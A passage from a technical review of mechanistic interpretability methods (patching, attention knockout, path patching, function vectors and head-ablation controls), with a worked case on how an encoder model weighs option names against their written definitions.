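| 3 | green: return the metal | green: return the fruit |
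| 4 | grey: return the bird | grey: return the bird |
| Record | sigma, orange, iron, wren | omega, lemon, tin, crow |
| Tag | grey | red |

Each record lists the glyph, fruit, metal and bird in that order. The correct answers are "wren" for the base prompt and "tin" for the source prompt. Patching the last token from the source run into the base run then has five informative outcomes:

- **"orange"**: the state carried the slot, because the second rule in the base prompt requests the fruit.
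- **"sigma"**: the state carried the tag "red", which requests the glyph in the base prompt.
- **"iron"**: the state carried the request for the metal.
- **"tin"**: the state carried the finished answer.
- **"wren"**: the patch had no effect strong enough to change the answer.

Running this in every layer would show whether the model switches from one kind of information to another, as it did in the stories about drinks. The metal is third in both records, so "iron" could also mean that the state carried the field's position in the record. Adding a fifth field and listing the metal last in the source record would distinguish these explanations. Exchanging keys and values separately could then show whether the slot affects which positions a head attends to or what it copies.

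If models find rules using an imprecise representation of their position, they should also sometimes apply a neighbouring rule when the right one is in the middle of a longer list. Compliance rates like those in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* can't test this, because they measure whether the model followed a constraint, not which one it followed instead.

Even for simple pairs, models don't always use order labels. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, an instruction-tuned model, two options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then copied in states from a prompt with the letters swapped. Copying only the states at the last token of each option's word and the whitespace after it changed nearly all the answers, although those tokens were identical in both prompts. An order label would also have been the same in both, so the states must have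 linked each letter directly to its option's text.

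## Worked case: an option's name against its written definition

A rule can also be the definition of an answer option. Laya, an open-weight model with 421 million parameters, answers multiple-choice questions about a text without generating words. The user gives each option a short name, such as "billing", and a description, such as "invoices, payments and refunds". The description states the rule for choosing the option, and the name should only be a label. *Deneb-Vritra*, a study from November 2026, uses knockout and patching to find out whether the name or the description determines Laya's answers, and where the network reads it.

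### The model and the test

Laya's input contains the question, then the options, then the text. A mask token, the option's *marker*, stands in front of each option. The network is an encoder, so it has no causal mask. It has 28 layers, numbered from 0. In every third layer, a token can attend to the whole input. In the other layers, it can attend only to the 64 tokens on each side, which covers most of an input that averages 101 tokens. Two more layers, the *option head*, then let the positions exchange information again, and a small network converts the vector at each marker into a score. The option with the highest score is the answer, so the markers serve as the answer position, one for each option.

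Normally the name and the description point to the same option, and a right answer doesn't show which one the model used. The researchers therefore moved each name onto the next option's description and left everything else alone. Here is an invented example for the text "I was charged twice":

| Option | Original name | Name after the swap | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | billing | other | invoices, payments and refunds |
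| 2 | technical | billing | faults and login problems |
| 3 | other | technical | anything else |

Option 1 is correct both times, because its description fits. A model that chooses option 2 after the swap has followed the name. Choosing option 3 is also wrong, but doesn't count as following the name.

Every description keeps its place, so the order of the descriptions can't explain a changed answer. This matters because Khan and L (2026) found in *Maya a1* that the released version of this model changed its answer on 25.8% of the same 951 questions when they only reordered the options.

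Swapping the names might also change the model's choice regardless of what the names mean. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, using another set of questions. When they swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two definitions, Laya chose a different definition 76.9% of the time. When they swapped "0" and "1", it did so 6.5% of the time, so swapping alone has a small effect.

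### Either channel is enough until they disagree

The main comparison covers three versions of Laya: the released one, one that the researchers fine-tuned on 2,818 synthetic questions, and a *name-randomised* one. The last also trained on renamed copies of 30% of the multiple-choice questions. In these copies the names became letters, numbers or random strings, or moved onto the wrong descriptions. All figures are percentages of the 951 questions:

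| Model | Right, original names | Right, descriptions deleted | Right, letters as names | Follows the name after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 69.9 | 69.6 | 68.1 | 52.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.4 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 58.8 |
| Name-randomised | 87.5 | 83.0 | 86.1 | 10.9 |

Deleting every description lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 2.6 points, and replacing the names with letters lowered it by about one. Either result alone would suggest that the missing part hardly matters. The letters column shows that the descriptions are nearly sufficient too, although the study concludes that the names carry nearly all of the evidence. For 270 of the questions, the description repeats the name, so using letters doesn't fully remove it. Only the swap shows that the model usually follows the name when the name and description conflict.

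Fine-tuning may not have strengthened the preference for names, although the study suggests it did. The released model's rate was 52.7%, but three other training runs with the same recipe gave rates between 47.8% and 55.8%.

Name randomisation worked because it included names that conflicted with their descriptions. Training only on copies with meaningless names left the rate at 51.6%, while training only on copies with misplaced names lowered it to 6.8%. Meaningless names train a model to use descriptions when names are uninformative, but not to follow a description over a name that contradicts it.

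Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, had already traced the behaviour to the way Laya writes each option into its input, as the name, a colon and the description. When they left the name out, changing it had no effect, which was certain because the inputs were then identical. In a more informative test, they added names to the input of VON, a similar model that normally receives only the descriptions. When the names contradicted the descriptions, VON's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. These results show that the name in the input causes the effect, but not how it reaches the decision.

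### Cutting the markers off from the names

For the interventions, the researchers drew 80 questions from each of four sets of options (departments, topics, hardware failures and sentiment). The fine-tuned model follows the name most often on sentiment, and equal sampling gives that set more weight, so its starting rate here is 66.9% instead of 58.8%. They then stopped each marker from attending to chosen tokens:

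| What the markers can't attend to | Layers | Follows the name after the swap | Right, original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | – | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Own name | 14–17 | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Own name | All | 3.8% | 90.6% |
| Own description | 14–17 | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| Own description | All | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| Question | 14–17 | 66.6% | 90.9% |
| Other options | 14–17 | 66.9% | 90.3% |

Blocking the name made the model follow the description, and blocking the description made it follow the name even more. Blocking the question or the other options in the same layers had almost no effect, so a general disturbance can't explain the result. The effect also held on sets not used to choose the components. On hardware failures and sentiment, blocking the name in layers 14 to 17 lowered how often the model followed the name from 75.0% to 19.4%.

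The study places the reading in layers 14 to 19, but a narrower range would fit the data. Blocking layers 16 to 19 worked about as well as blocking layers 14 to 17, and these two windows share only layers 16 and 17. Blocking layers 12 to 15 lowered the rate only to 56.6%, and blocking layers 18 to 21 only to 51.6%. Blocking layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41.2 points, about four fifths of the effect of the best windows. Of the other layers, only 13, 17 and 20 lowered it by at least five points when blocked alone.

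Another test suggests that the model doesn't read names only around layer 16. The researchers deleted the descriptions, so that the name was the only clue to each option, and applied the same blocks. Random guessing would score about 25% on these questions.

| Model | No block | Own name, layers 14–17 | Own name, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 69.6% | 63.2% | 17.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 83.8% | 61.5% | 12.7% |
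| Name-randomised | 83.0% | 24.8% | 10.5% |

With layers 14 to 17 blocked, the fine-tuned model still answered correctly 61.5% of the time, so it must have got much of the names' content in other layers. The swap test misses this because it only measures whether the answer follows the name or the description. Weakening the name's influence may be enough to make the answer follow the description, even if the model still reads the name in other layers. The four-layer block reduced accuracy to the level of guessing only in the name-randomised model.

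Blocking all layers pushed accuracy below that level, possibly because a marker could still attend to the other options' names. If the model used a neighbouring option's name in place of the marker's own, it would give a high score to the wrong option.

After the swap, the option with the correct name led the option with the correct description by a median of 12.2 logits. Blocking the name turned this into a deficit of 22.4, and blocking the description increased the lead to 23.0. If the two influences added up, the lead without a block would be about 23.0 − 22.4 = 0.6. Medians don't add exactly, but the gap between 0.6 and 12.2 is large. Blocking one also frees attention weight that can go to the other, which may be why both effects look so strong.

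### Patching the same conflict

For patching, the base prompt had swapped names and the source prompt had the original ones. The researchers copied states at one kind of token, after one layer at a time, and measured how much of the correct option's lead over its best competitor returned. These are the restoration values for the fine-tuned model on departments and topics:

| Patched after layer | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
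|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Name tokens | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Restoring the markers up to layer 12 has no effect, because information from the misplaced names still reaches them in later layers. Restoring the name tokens at those layers works for the same reason. By layer 24, the markers hold all the relevant information, so restoring the names no longer works.

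The patching and knockout results agree on specific layers as well as the general region. The markers' curve jumps at layers 13 and 16 and barely moves between 13 and 15, matching the layers where blocking the name mattered. On hardware failures and sentiment, the largest jump is again at layer 16, from 0.14 to 0.70. This agreement is informative because the two methods could have disagreed. Patching shows that the markers' states are sufficient to restore the decision, and the knockout shows that the markers' attention to the name is largely necessary for the model to follow the name over the definition.

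After layer 16 the two restoration values add up to 1.46, so they can't be shares of one total. They don't show that 90% of the name's content had moved and 10% remained, because either patch can repair part of the same damage.

Patching the description tokens, the question or the text restored at most 0.05 in any layer. The descriptions may still matter, because their wording is the same in both prompts and patching them can transfer only information their tokens received from the names. The null result shows that the name doesn't reach the markers through the description tokens, and blocking attention between names and descriptions supports this. To trace the written rule itself, one would have to swap the descriptions, keep the names in place, and patch the description tokens.

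### Why the heads and whole layers gave a different picture

The researchers also replaced the output of each of the model's 448 attention heads with its average. Replacing any single head lowered name-following by at most 8.8 points. Replacing the ten heads with the largest effects on the scores lowered the name-following rate on hardware failures and sentiment from 75.0% to 66.9%, compared with 73.6% for ten random heads. Replacing the top 80 lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names also fell to 41.9%, so those heads clearly affected more than name-following.

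Redundancy probably explains some of this. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves that removing one of several sufficient components can change nothing. The interventions also differ in scope, because the knockout removes one kind of read, while replacing a head's output removes everything that head does at every position.

The difference is clearest for whole layers. Blocking the markers' reads of their names in layer 16 lowered name-following by 41.2 points, but replacing the output of all 16 heads in that layer lowered it by less than five points. The markers read both names and descriptions there, so removing all of the layer's attention weakens the influence of both. Replacing a whole layer's head outputs lowered name-following most in layer 12, where blocking the name reads made little difference. According to the study, this experiment identifies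 the same region, but it gives nearly the opposite result for the most important layer.

Attention weights only partly predicted which layers mattered. Markers attended most to their own names in layers 5, 6, 13, 16, 17 and 20. The last four were the only layers where blocking this attention had a clear effect, while blocking attention to the name anywhere in layers 0 to 7 changed the rate by at most 0.6 points. Across individual heads, attention to the name had a rank correlation of just 0.01 with the effect of replacing the head. The head with the second-largest effect, in layer 15, barely attended to the markers' own names. It may have helped prepare information that other heads read later.

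### How does the text reach the decision?

When the researchers stopped the markers from attending to the text in all 28 layers, accuracy with the original names stayed at 90.3%. The model can't route a complaint without information from it, so that information must have reached the markers some other way.

The name and description tokens could have acted as relay tokens, since they can attend to the text throughout. The option head is another possible route, because the block covered only the encoder. In the head's first layer, 19.2% of the markers' attention went to the text. This supports Brom's *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which describes the head as mixing all positions. Khan and L describe it as connecting only the markers, which would rule out this route.

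Skipping the option head left accuracy at 89.4%, so the head isn't needed when the encoder is intact. But either route might be enough on its own, so the experimenter would have to apply both interventions at once. If accuracy stayed high, the text's content must have travelled through other tokens in the encoder.

A relay through the option tokens would also change what "reading the name" means. By layer 16, the token "billing" could have attended to "I was charged twice" in many earlier layers. Its representation may already encode that the two match, and the marker might read that information instead of the word. Blocking attention from the name tokens to the text in the layers below 14 would help distinguish these two possibilities, much as changing the record helps distinguish a request from a finished answer.

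### What name randomisation changed

The name-randomised model followed the name on only 11.2% of the sampled questions. When the researchers blocked the markers from attending to their descriptions in layers 14 to 17, name-following rose to 55.9%, and blocking this attention in all layers raised it to 68.8%. The study concludes that the model still reads the name, but the description outweighs it.

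Other results support this. Blocking the name in the same four layers lowered the rate further, from 11.2% to 4.7%, so names had some influence even when the descriptions were not blocked. The model also answered 83.0% of questions correctly when given only the names. It remains unclear how the description overrides the name. It might contribute a stronger signal at the marker, or it might draw attention away from the name, in which case blocking the description would itself have increased the name's influence.

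The researchers repeated the comparison with two models that had never trained on hardware failures or sentiment. Blocking the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised name-following in the name-randomised one from 15.9% to 58.1%. The most effective four-layer window for blocking names was 14 to 17 in four of the five models and 16 to 19 in the other. The training helped less on options the model had not trained on. On the full question pool, the same name-randomised model followed the name 27.3% of the time for those options, compared with 9.2% for the options it had trained on.

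To see which weights had changed the behaviour, the researchers copied layers from the name-randomised model into the fine-tuned one, a procedure called *grafting*. On hardware failures and sentiment, name-following fell as follows:

| Copied weights | Follows the name after the swap |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Layers 0–13 | 35.0% |
| Layers 14–27 | 35.6% |
| Option head and scorer | 75.0% |
| Everything | 14.4% |

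Each half of the encoder achieved about two thirds of the full reduction. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the improvement in accuracy under swapped names. The lower half preserved 78% of that improvement, the upper half 72%, and the top seven layers only 5%.

The lower half matters even though the decisive reads happen above it, perhaps because its new weights change what the name and description tokens contain before the markers read them. Sun and colleagues argue in their work on weight patching that copying weights and copying activations test different things, so the two methods may identify different layers. The result also depended on the training data. In the pair of models trained without two of the option sets, the lower half gave 21% of the reduction and the upper half 45%.

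### Predictions and scope

Before running the experiments, the researchers wrote down twelve predictions with numerical thresholds, and nine failed. The failed predictions included that information from the names would reach the markers in layers 0 to 7, that a few heads would account for most of the effect, and that the option head would be essential. The three successful predictions were that patching the markers would restore the decision around the middle layers, that the name would remain decodable after randomisation, and that deleting descriptions would lower the score by less than five points.

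The nine failures are of different kinds. The researchers predicted a correlation of at least 0.6 in one test and found 0.51. Another test removed a direction that a probe had associated with the correct name, but this changed the scores less than removing a random direction did, so its failure is weak evidence about the model. No third party recorded when the researchers wrote the predictions. Still, publishing the predictions makes it harder to present a surprising location as if it had been expected.

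The localisation applies to one encoder architecture and was tested on synthetic questions with four sets of options. A language model with a causal mask would have to route the information differently, because a name that precedes its description can't attend to it. Longer inputs could also change the result in Laya, since most of its layers would no longer attend across the whole text.

The behaviour has been observed in more models than the localisation has. Azizi and colleagues wrote routing questions whose rule appears only in the description, such as a condition on the customer's plan. Replacing meaningful names with "A" and "B" raised accuracy from 74.2% to 89.3% in one version of Laya and from 78.9% to 90.9% in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model that they used to score the options. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, found that models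 that generate their answers, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, also used definitions inconsistently. Neither study shows whether those models process the name and the definition in the same layers, or whether one outweighs the other in the way it does in Laya.

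## Narrowing the path to attention heads, keys and values

Blocking and patching can show that the answer position gets the request from a certain token in a certain range of layers. But each of those layers has many attention heads, and each head depends on queries, keys and values that earlier heads may have shaped. Replacing one head's output doesn't isolate its role, because every later layer takes the altered residual stream as input. To find the route, the experimenter has to change the connection between two components and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

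### Changing one connection at a time

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced *path patching* for this purpose. It changes what one component, the sender, contributes to another, the receiver. In the running example, the sender might be a head in layer 12 that copies the request into a word of the closing line, and the receiver a head in layer 20 through which the answer position reads that word. The test then goes like this:

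1. Run the model on the base prompt and on the source prompt, and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run the base prompt again with the sender's output from the source run. Hold all other heads at their base outputs, let the feed-forward blocks recompute, and save the key and value that the receiver would now compute at the closing word.
3. Run the base prompt once more and change nothing except that key and value. Let everything after the receiver recompute normally.
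4. Measure the change in the logit difference $D$.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 stops the change from reaching the receiver through a third head. Wang and colleagues count routes through feed-forward blocks as direct.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, illustrate the idea with a network of two functions:

$$G(x) = f_1(A) + A, \qquad A = f_0(x) + x .$$

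The output of $f_0$ reaches the end both through $f_1$ and directly. As a made-up example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, with $x = 1$ in the base run and $x = 2$ in the source run. The output of $f_0$ is then 2 in the base run and 4 in the source run.

| Where the source run's 4 replaces the 2 | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12 | 0 |
| On both routes | 30 | 18 |
| Only on the route through $f_1$ | 28 | 16 |
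| Only on the direct route | 14 | 2 |

Ordinary patching gives the total of 18, and path patching splits it into 16 and 2. In a real network, the parts may not add up to the total, because later layers can combine them non-linearly.

Wang and colleagues used the method on GPT-2 small's name task from the noise comparison, where "Mary" is the right answer because "John" occurs twice. Their source prompts had three unrelated names. They worked backwards from the output, first patching each head's direct connection to the logits. This identified three copying heads that strongly promoted the right name and two that suppressed it.

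Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs the copying heads to "Mary". They patched only the queries, because the heads simply copy the values, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. This revealed four earlier heads that reduce attention to the repeated name. The information that "John" occurs twice therefore affects the answer by changing where later heads attend.

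A rule could work in the same way. If "glyph" changes the query of a head that copies from the record, that head can output "sigma" without attending to the field line. Blocking the head's attention to the field line would then have no effect, but patching its query would reveal the rule's influence.

Testing every connection takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs in which the sender is in an earlier layer than the receiver, or 28,512 connections if queries, keys and values count separately. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes edge attribution patching, a shortcut that uses gradient estimates to rank connections by importance. The top-ranked connections still need exact tests, because gradient estimates failed badly for the robot model π0.5.

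### Testing a complete explanation

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching from single connections to whole explanations. An explanation lists the paths that matter. The experimenter feeds the original input to those paths and a different input to all the others, then checks how far the output moves. If $\delta$ measures the difference between two outputs, the *proportion explained* is

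$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(\text{original run},\ \text{run with only the listed paths intact})\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(\text{original run},\ \text{run on the other input})\right]} .$$

They tested a well-known account of *induction heads*, the heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. On the simplest version, the query depends only on the current word and the value only on the word to be copied. The key depends only on an earlier head that attends one token back. In a small model with two attention layers, they replaced inputs to two such heads:

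| Input to the induction heads | Simplest account | Refined account |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

Here 0% means no better than assuming the two heads don't matter. The refined account adds routes by which first-layer heads process the same words, and limits the key to information from the preceding token. The key score hardly improved, which suggests that tokens further back matter too. So an account can include the right heads and still explain less than a third of what they do.

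The score depends on the comparison input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that if this input makes the model perform extremely badly, the denominator is so large that even a poor explanation scores near 100%.

### Heads that supply a written instruction

Davidson and colleagues looked for the heads that supply the task when a prompt contains an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city". They averaged each head's output at the last token over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then inserted this average, $\bar{a}_t$ for head $a$ and task $t$, into a prompt $\tilde{p}$ with uninformative text in place of the instruction, and measured the gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

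$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a := \bar{a}_t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p}), \qquad v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_t .$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks, and the sum $v_t$ is the task's *function vector*. The test was to add $v_t$ to the residual stream about a third of the way up the network, on prompts that contained only the query.

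The uninformative text was either a token sequence sampled from the model, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. All three matched the real instruction in probability and at least roughly in length. An instruction for another task still indicates that there is a task, while the other two don't. Comparing how heads rank with each kind of text could therefore help separate heads that respond to the presence of an instruction from heads that respond to its content. Davidson and colleagues averaged over all three, so their main results combine the two roles. They report that the top heads didn't differ greatly between the kinds of text.

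Adding the function vector raised average accuracy across about 50 simple tasks from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Vectors built from the lowest-scoring heads, or from heads unrelated to either way of prompting, left accuracy at or below its starting level. The method worked poorly in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, probably because the vector was added at the wrong depth.

They also built vectors from prompts with solved examples. The 20 instruction heads and the 20 example heads had 7 in common in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would have 0.4 in common on average. The instruction heads had smaller individual effects than the example heads, which suggests that the effect of instructions is spread across more heads.

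Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding one. But in some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention rather than from different information.

A function vector is evidence that the summed outputs of some attention heads are sufficient to make the model perform a task that the prompt doesn't mention. It doesn't show which tokens the heads read, or whether the instruction changed where they attended or what they copied.

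### Exchanging keys and values separately

To separate these two effects, the experimenter can copy only the rule token's key or only its value from the source run.

The three-token head from the knockout example gave "glyph" a weight of 0.6 and had an output of 3.7. Suppose that "fruit" in the same place has a value of −3 instead of 5, and a key that lowers the exponential of its score from 6 to 1:

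| Taken from "fruit" | Weight on the field word | Head's output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Key | 0.2 | 2.4 | −1.3 |
| Value | 0.6 | −1.1 | −4.8 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.8 | −2.9 |

The separate changes add up to −6.1, more than twice the joint change. The head multiplies each value by its attention weight, so the new value has less effect once the new key has lowered that weight. An experiment should therefore include the joint exchange as well as the separate ones.

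Even the joint exchange misses some of the ways a rule can affect attention. In the running example, the request may change the query at the answer position, as in GPT-2's name task. If the rule comes before the record, it can also change the keys of the record's tokens. Each route needs its own patch.

In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) exchanged keys and values in Motus, a robot model that predicts future video frames together with movements. A separate text encoder processes the instruction, and the video tokens receive information from it through *cross-attention*, in which the queries come from the video and the keys and values from the text. Motus generates its predictions by gradually removing noise over 20 steps.

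The paired instructions differed in one word and came with the same image and the same starting noise. Ji and colleagues measured how far a patch moved the predicted actions $x$ towards those for the source instruction:

$$\lambda = \frac{(x_{\text{patched}} - x_{\text{base}}) \cdot (x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}})}{\lVert x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2} .$$

A score of 0 means no movement in that direction, and 1 means the whole distance. These are the results of exchanges in layers 1 to 10 during the first step, where most of the instruction's effect arose:

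| Taken from the source instruction | $\lambda$ | Runs that switched to the source behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All keys | 0.875 | 28 of 36 |
| All values | About 0 | 0 of 36 |
| Key of the changed word only | 0.844 | 27 of 36 |

Exchanging the values had almost no effect, even when done in all layers and steps. The size of the disturbance can't explain the contrast, because both exchanges changed the attention output by about 19% of its norm. Ji and colleagues also exchanged the keys of the 47 tokens that the two instructions shared before the changed word. This altered the output more than changing the single key did, but gave a score of only 0.041.

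In this model, then, the changed word acts mainly by changing how much the video tokens draw on each part of the instruction. This is different from directing attention to an object. About three quarters of the resulting change was the same at every video position, which fits a general choice such as which arm to use.

The results are weak evidence about written rules in a language model. Only 6 of the 87 instruction pairs reliably changed the behaviour of the one Motus version tested, and all six concerned spatial references or the choice of arm. Motus's text encoder also computes the instruction's representation before the video tokens attend to it, whereas a language model updates the rule's states in every layer, and later tokens can relay them. The control with shared tokens wouldn't be a useful test in a language model, because it couldn't fail under a causal mask, which was also true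 of the control in the Llama experiments.

### Finding out what a token passes on

Exchanging the key and value together can also show which information in a token's state reaches the answer position. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied this in small transformers that they trained to extract one digit of a number. The prompt gives the number, a base and the digit's position. For 255 in base 16, the digit at position 0 is 15, since 255 = 15 × 16 + 15.

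The position token came after the number and the base, so it could collect information about both. Linear probes recovered intermediate results from it, such as the number divided by the base raised to the digit position. The probe for this quotient accounted for 96% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.96$). This suggested that the model computes the quotient at the position token and then passes it on.

To test this, Darade and Thorat gave the output positions the key and value that this token had in another prompt. They did this in every layer, without changing the token's own state. When the other prompt differed only in the number or only in the base, the answer never changed. When it differed only in the digit position, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The route therefore carried the requested position and not the quotient, even though the quotient was easy to decode.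 The probes had recovered much of this information before the model was trained, so their success was weak evidence of a learned computation.

Swapping the key and value between prompts in layer 1 alone made the model give the other prompt's answer in 67.63% of cases on average, though the rate ranged from 42.72% to 81.13% across the three trained models. Blocking attention also indicated that this layer mattered. Accuracy stayed at 91.04% when the output positions couldn't attend to the position token in layers 2 to 9, but fell to 35.06% when layer 1 was also blocked.

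This design can test whether "glyph" passes on the request or the retrieved answer. The experimenter would take the key and value at "glyph" from a prompt with the same request but "omega" in the record, and supply them only to the answer position. If the answer changes to "omega", the direct route carries the retrieved value. If the answer stays "sigma", but substituting the key and value of "fruit" changes it to "orange", the direct route carries the request.

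A language model may not behave like the digit extractor, which had ten layers, learned a single task and received its request in one token. A rule's meaning may be spread over a sentence, and its direct route may carry almost nothing, as Li found for the escalation rule. In that case, researchers have to make the same exchange at the relay tokens.

### How much attention weights reveal

Looking for the heads that attend most to the rule, without these interventions, can be misleading. In the Motus experiments, attention to the instruction peaked in layers 24 to 28, where patching had negligible effects. Layer 0 also attended to the instruction more than layers 1 to 10 did, but patching it never gave a score above 0.027.

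In another part of Motus, the contents of heavily attended tokens also had little influence on the instruction's effect. The tokens that produce the actions put 61% of their attention on a set of tokens that encode the image and the instruction together, compared with 33% if attention were spread evenly. Replacing the contents of the encoding tokens with those from an unrelated scene preserved 98% to 101% of the instruction's effect in the pairs tested.

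In a second robot model, OpenWAM, Ji and colleagues found no correlation between success and attention to the words that differed between instructions (−0.01, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.21). The interval is wide enough to include a modest correlation, and averaging over all heads could hide a few that matter.

Attention weights become much more useful when an experimenter learns which heads to count. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gave each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scored a span of text $s$ by

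$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head pays to the span, averaged over the generated tokens. They fitted the coefficients to the results of actual knockouts. For each of 2,000 training examples, they hid random halves of the text from all heads 32 times and recorded how probable the original answer remained.

On new examples, the scores predicted the effects of hiding text about as well as running many knockouts on each example. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average over heads did poorly. Coefficients learned on a general dataset also worked well on specific tasks.

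Attention weights contain information about influence, but extracting it takes interventions. The score predicts the total effect of hiding a span. It doesn't identify the route by which the span affects the output, since a head can get a high coefficient just because its attention correlates with that of the heads that matter. The scores are also additive, so they can't represent a rule that appears twice when the answer breaks only if both copies are hidden. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested passages and reasoning steps, so the accuracy of such scores for rules is unknown.

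### Redundant paths and backup heads

Redundancy can also hide the effect of a head that the model uses. Wang and colleagues found *backup heads* in GPT-2 small that normally don't copy the right name to the output, but start doing so when the usual heads are disabled. According to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this kind of self-repair the "hydra effect".

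Path patching can reveal how much a backup head compensates for a disabled one. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 2 when the first is disabled. Disabling the first head then lowers the difference by only 1. If the experimenter instead removes only the head's direct contribution to the output and holds all other heads fixed, the backup can't respond and the difference falls by the full 3. The gap between the two measurements, here 2, is the amount of self-repair.

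The factual-retrieval study looked for redundancy between layers. For prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", it searched for a small set of layers sufficient to process the name, while layers outside the set received states from a prompt about another person. It then repeated the search with deeper layers allowed and found a different sufficient set for 80.1% of facts in Llama-3.1-8B and 82.7% in Qwen3-8B.

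In Llama, the original sets ended around layer 5 on average and the alternatives around layer 14. The study does not establish whether the model uses these deeper sets in an ordinary run, so they may be evidence only of what the network can do under intervention. The search was also greedy, so it could have missed further alternatives.

As in Laya, redundancy may help explain why blocking the five heads shared between sources had little effect in *Instruction Anchor*. Testing more heads together can reveal effects that redundancy hides, but it also does more general damage to the model, so group tests need stronger controls.

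### Controls for disabling heads

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a common way to disable a head disables something else. An attention layer with $H$ heads multiplies each head's output $o_h$ by its own part of the output matrix and adds up the results:

$$a = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)} o_h .$$

Setting $o_h$ to zero removes one head, but setting a head-sized slice of the sum $a$ to zero removes part of every head's output, because the matrix has already mixed them. Huang found this mistake in existing code. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured with the wrong method had a correlation of 0.06 with those from the right one, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

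The measure must also be able to rise or fall. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of items correctly on a word-copying task and none on an arithmetic task, so accuracy could barely rise on the first and could not fall on the second. Huang therefore used the log probability of the correct answer.

Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the copying items and tested them on the other half. Disabling one of them lowered the log probability by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. The same-layer comparison was important because four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where disabling a head can disrupt almost any task.

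The heads might still not be specific to copying. Disabling them also lowered the log probability on the arithmetic task, and the difference between the tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). The evidence was weaker in a repeat with more items (p = 0.274). In the smaller DistilGPT2, the difference was clearly larger than for random heads. Huang tested only these two related models and disabled heads by setting their outputs to zero, which can itself disrupt a network.

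Wang and colleagues used a milder replacement, each head's average output over sentences with the same template but unrelated names. In the running example, records with only one field could again be used to test specificity.
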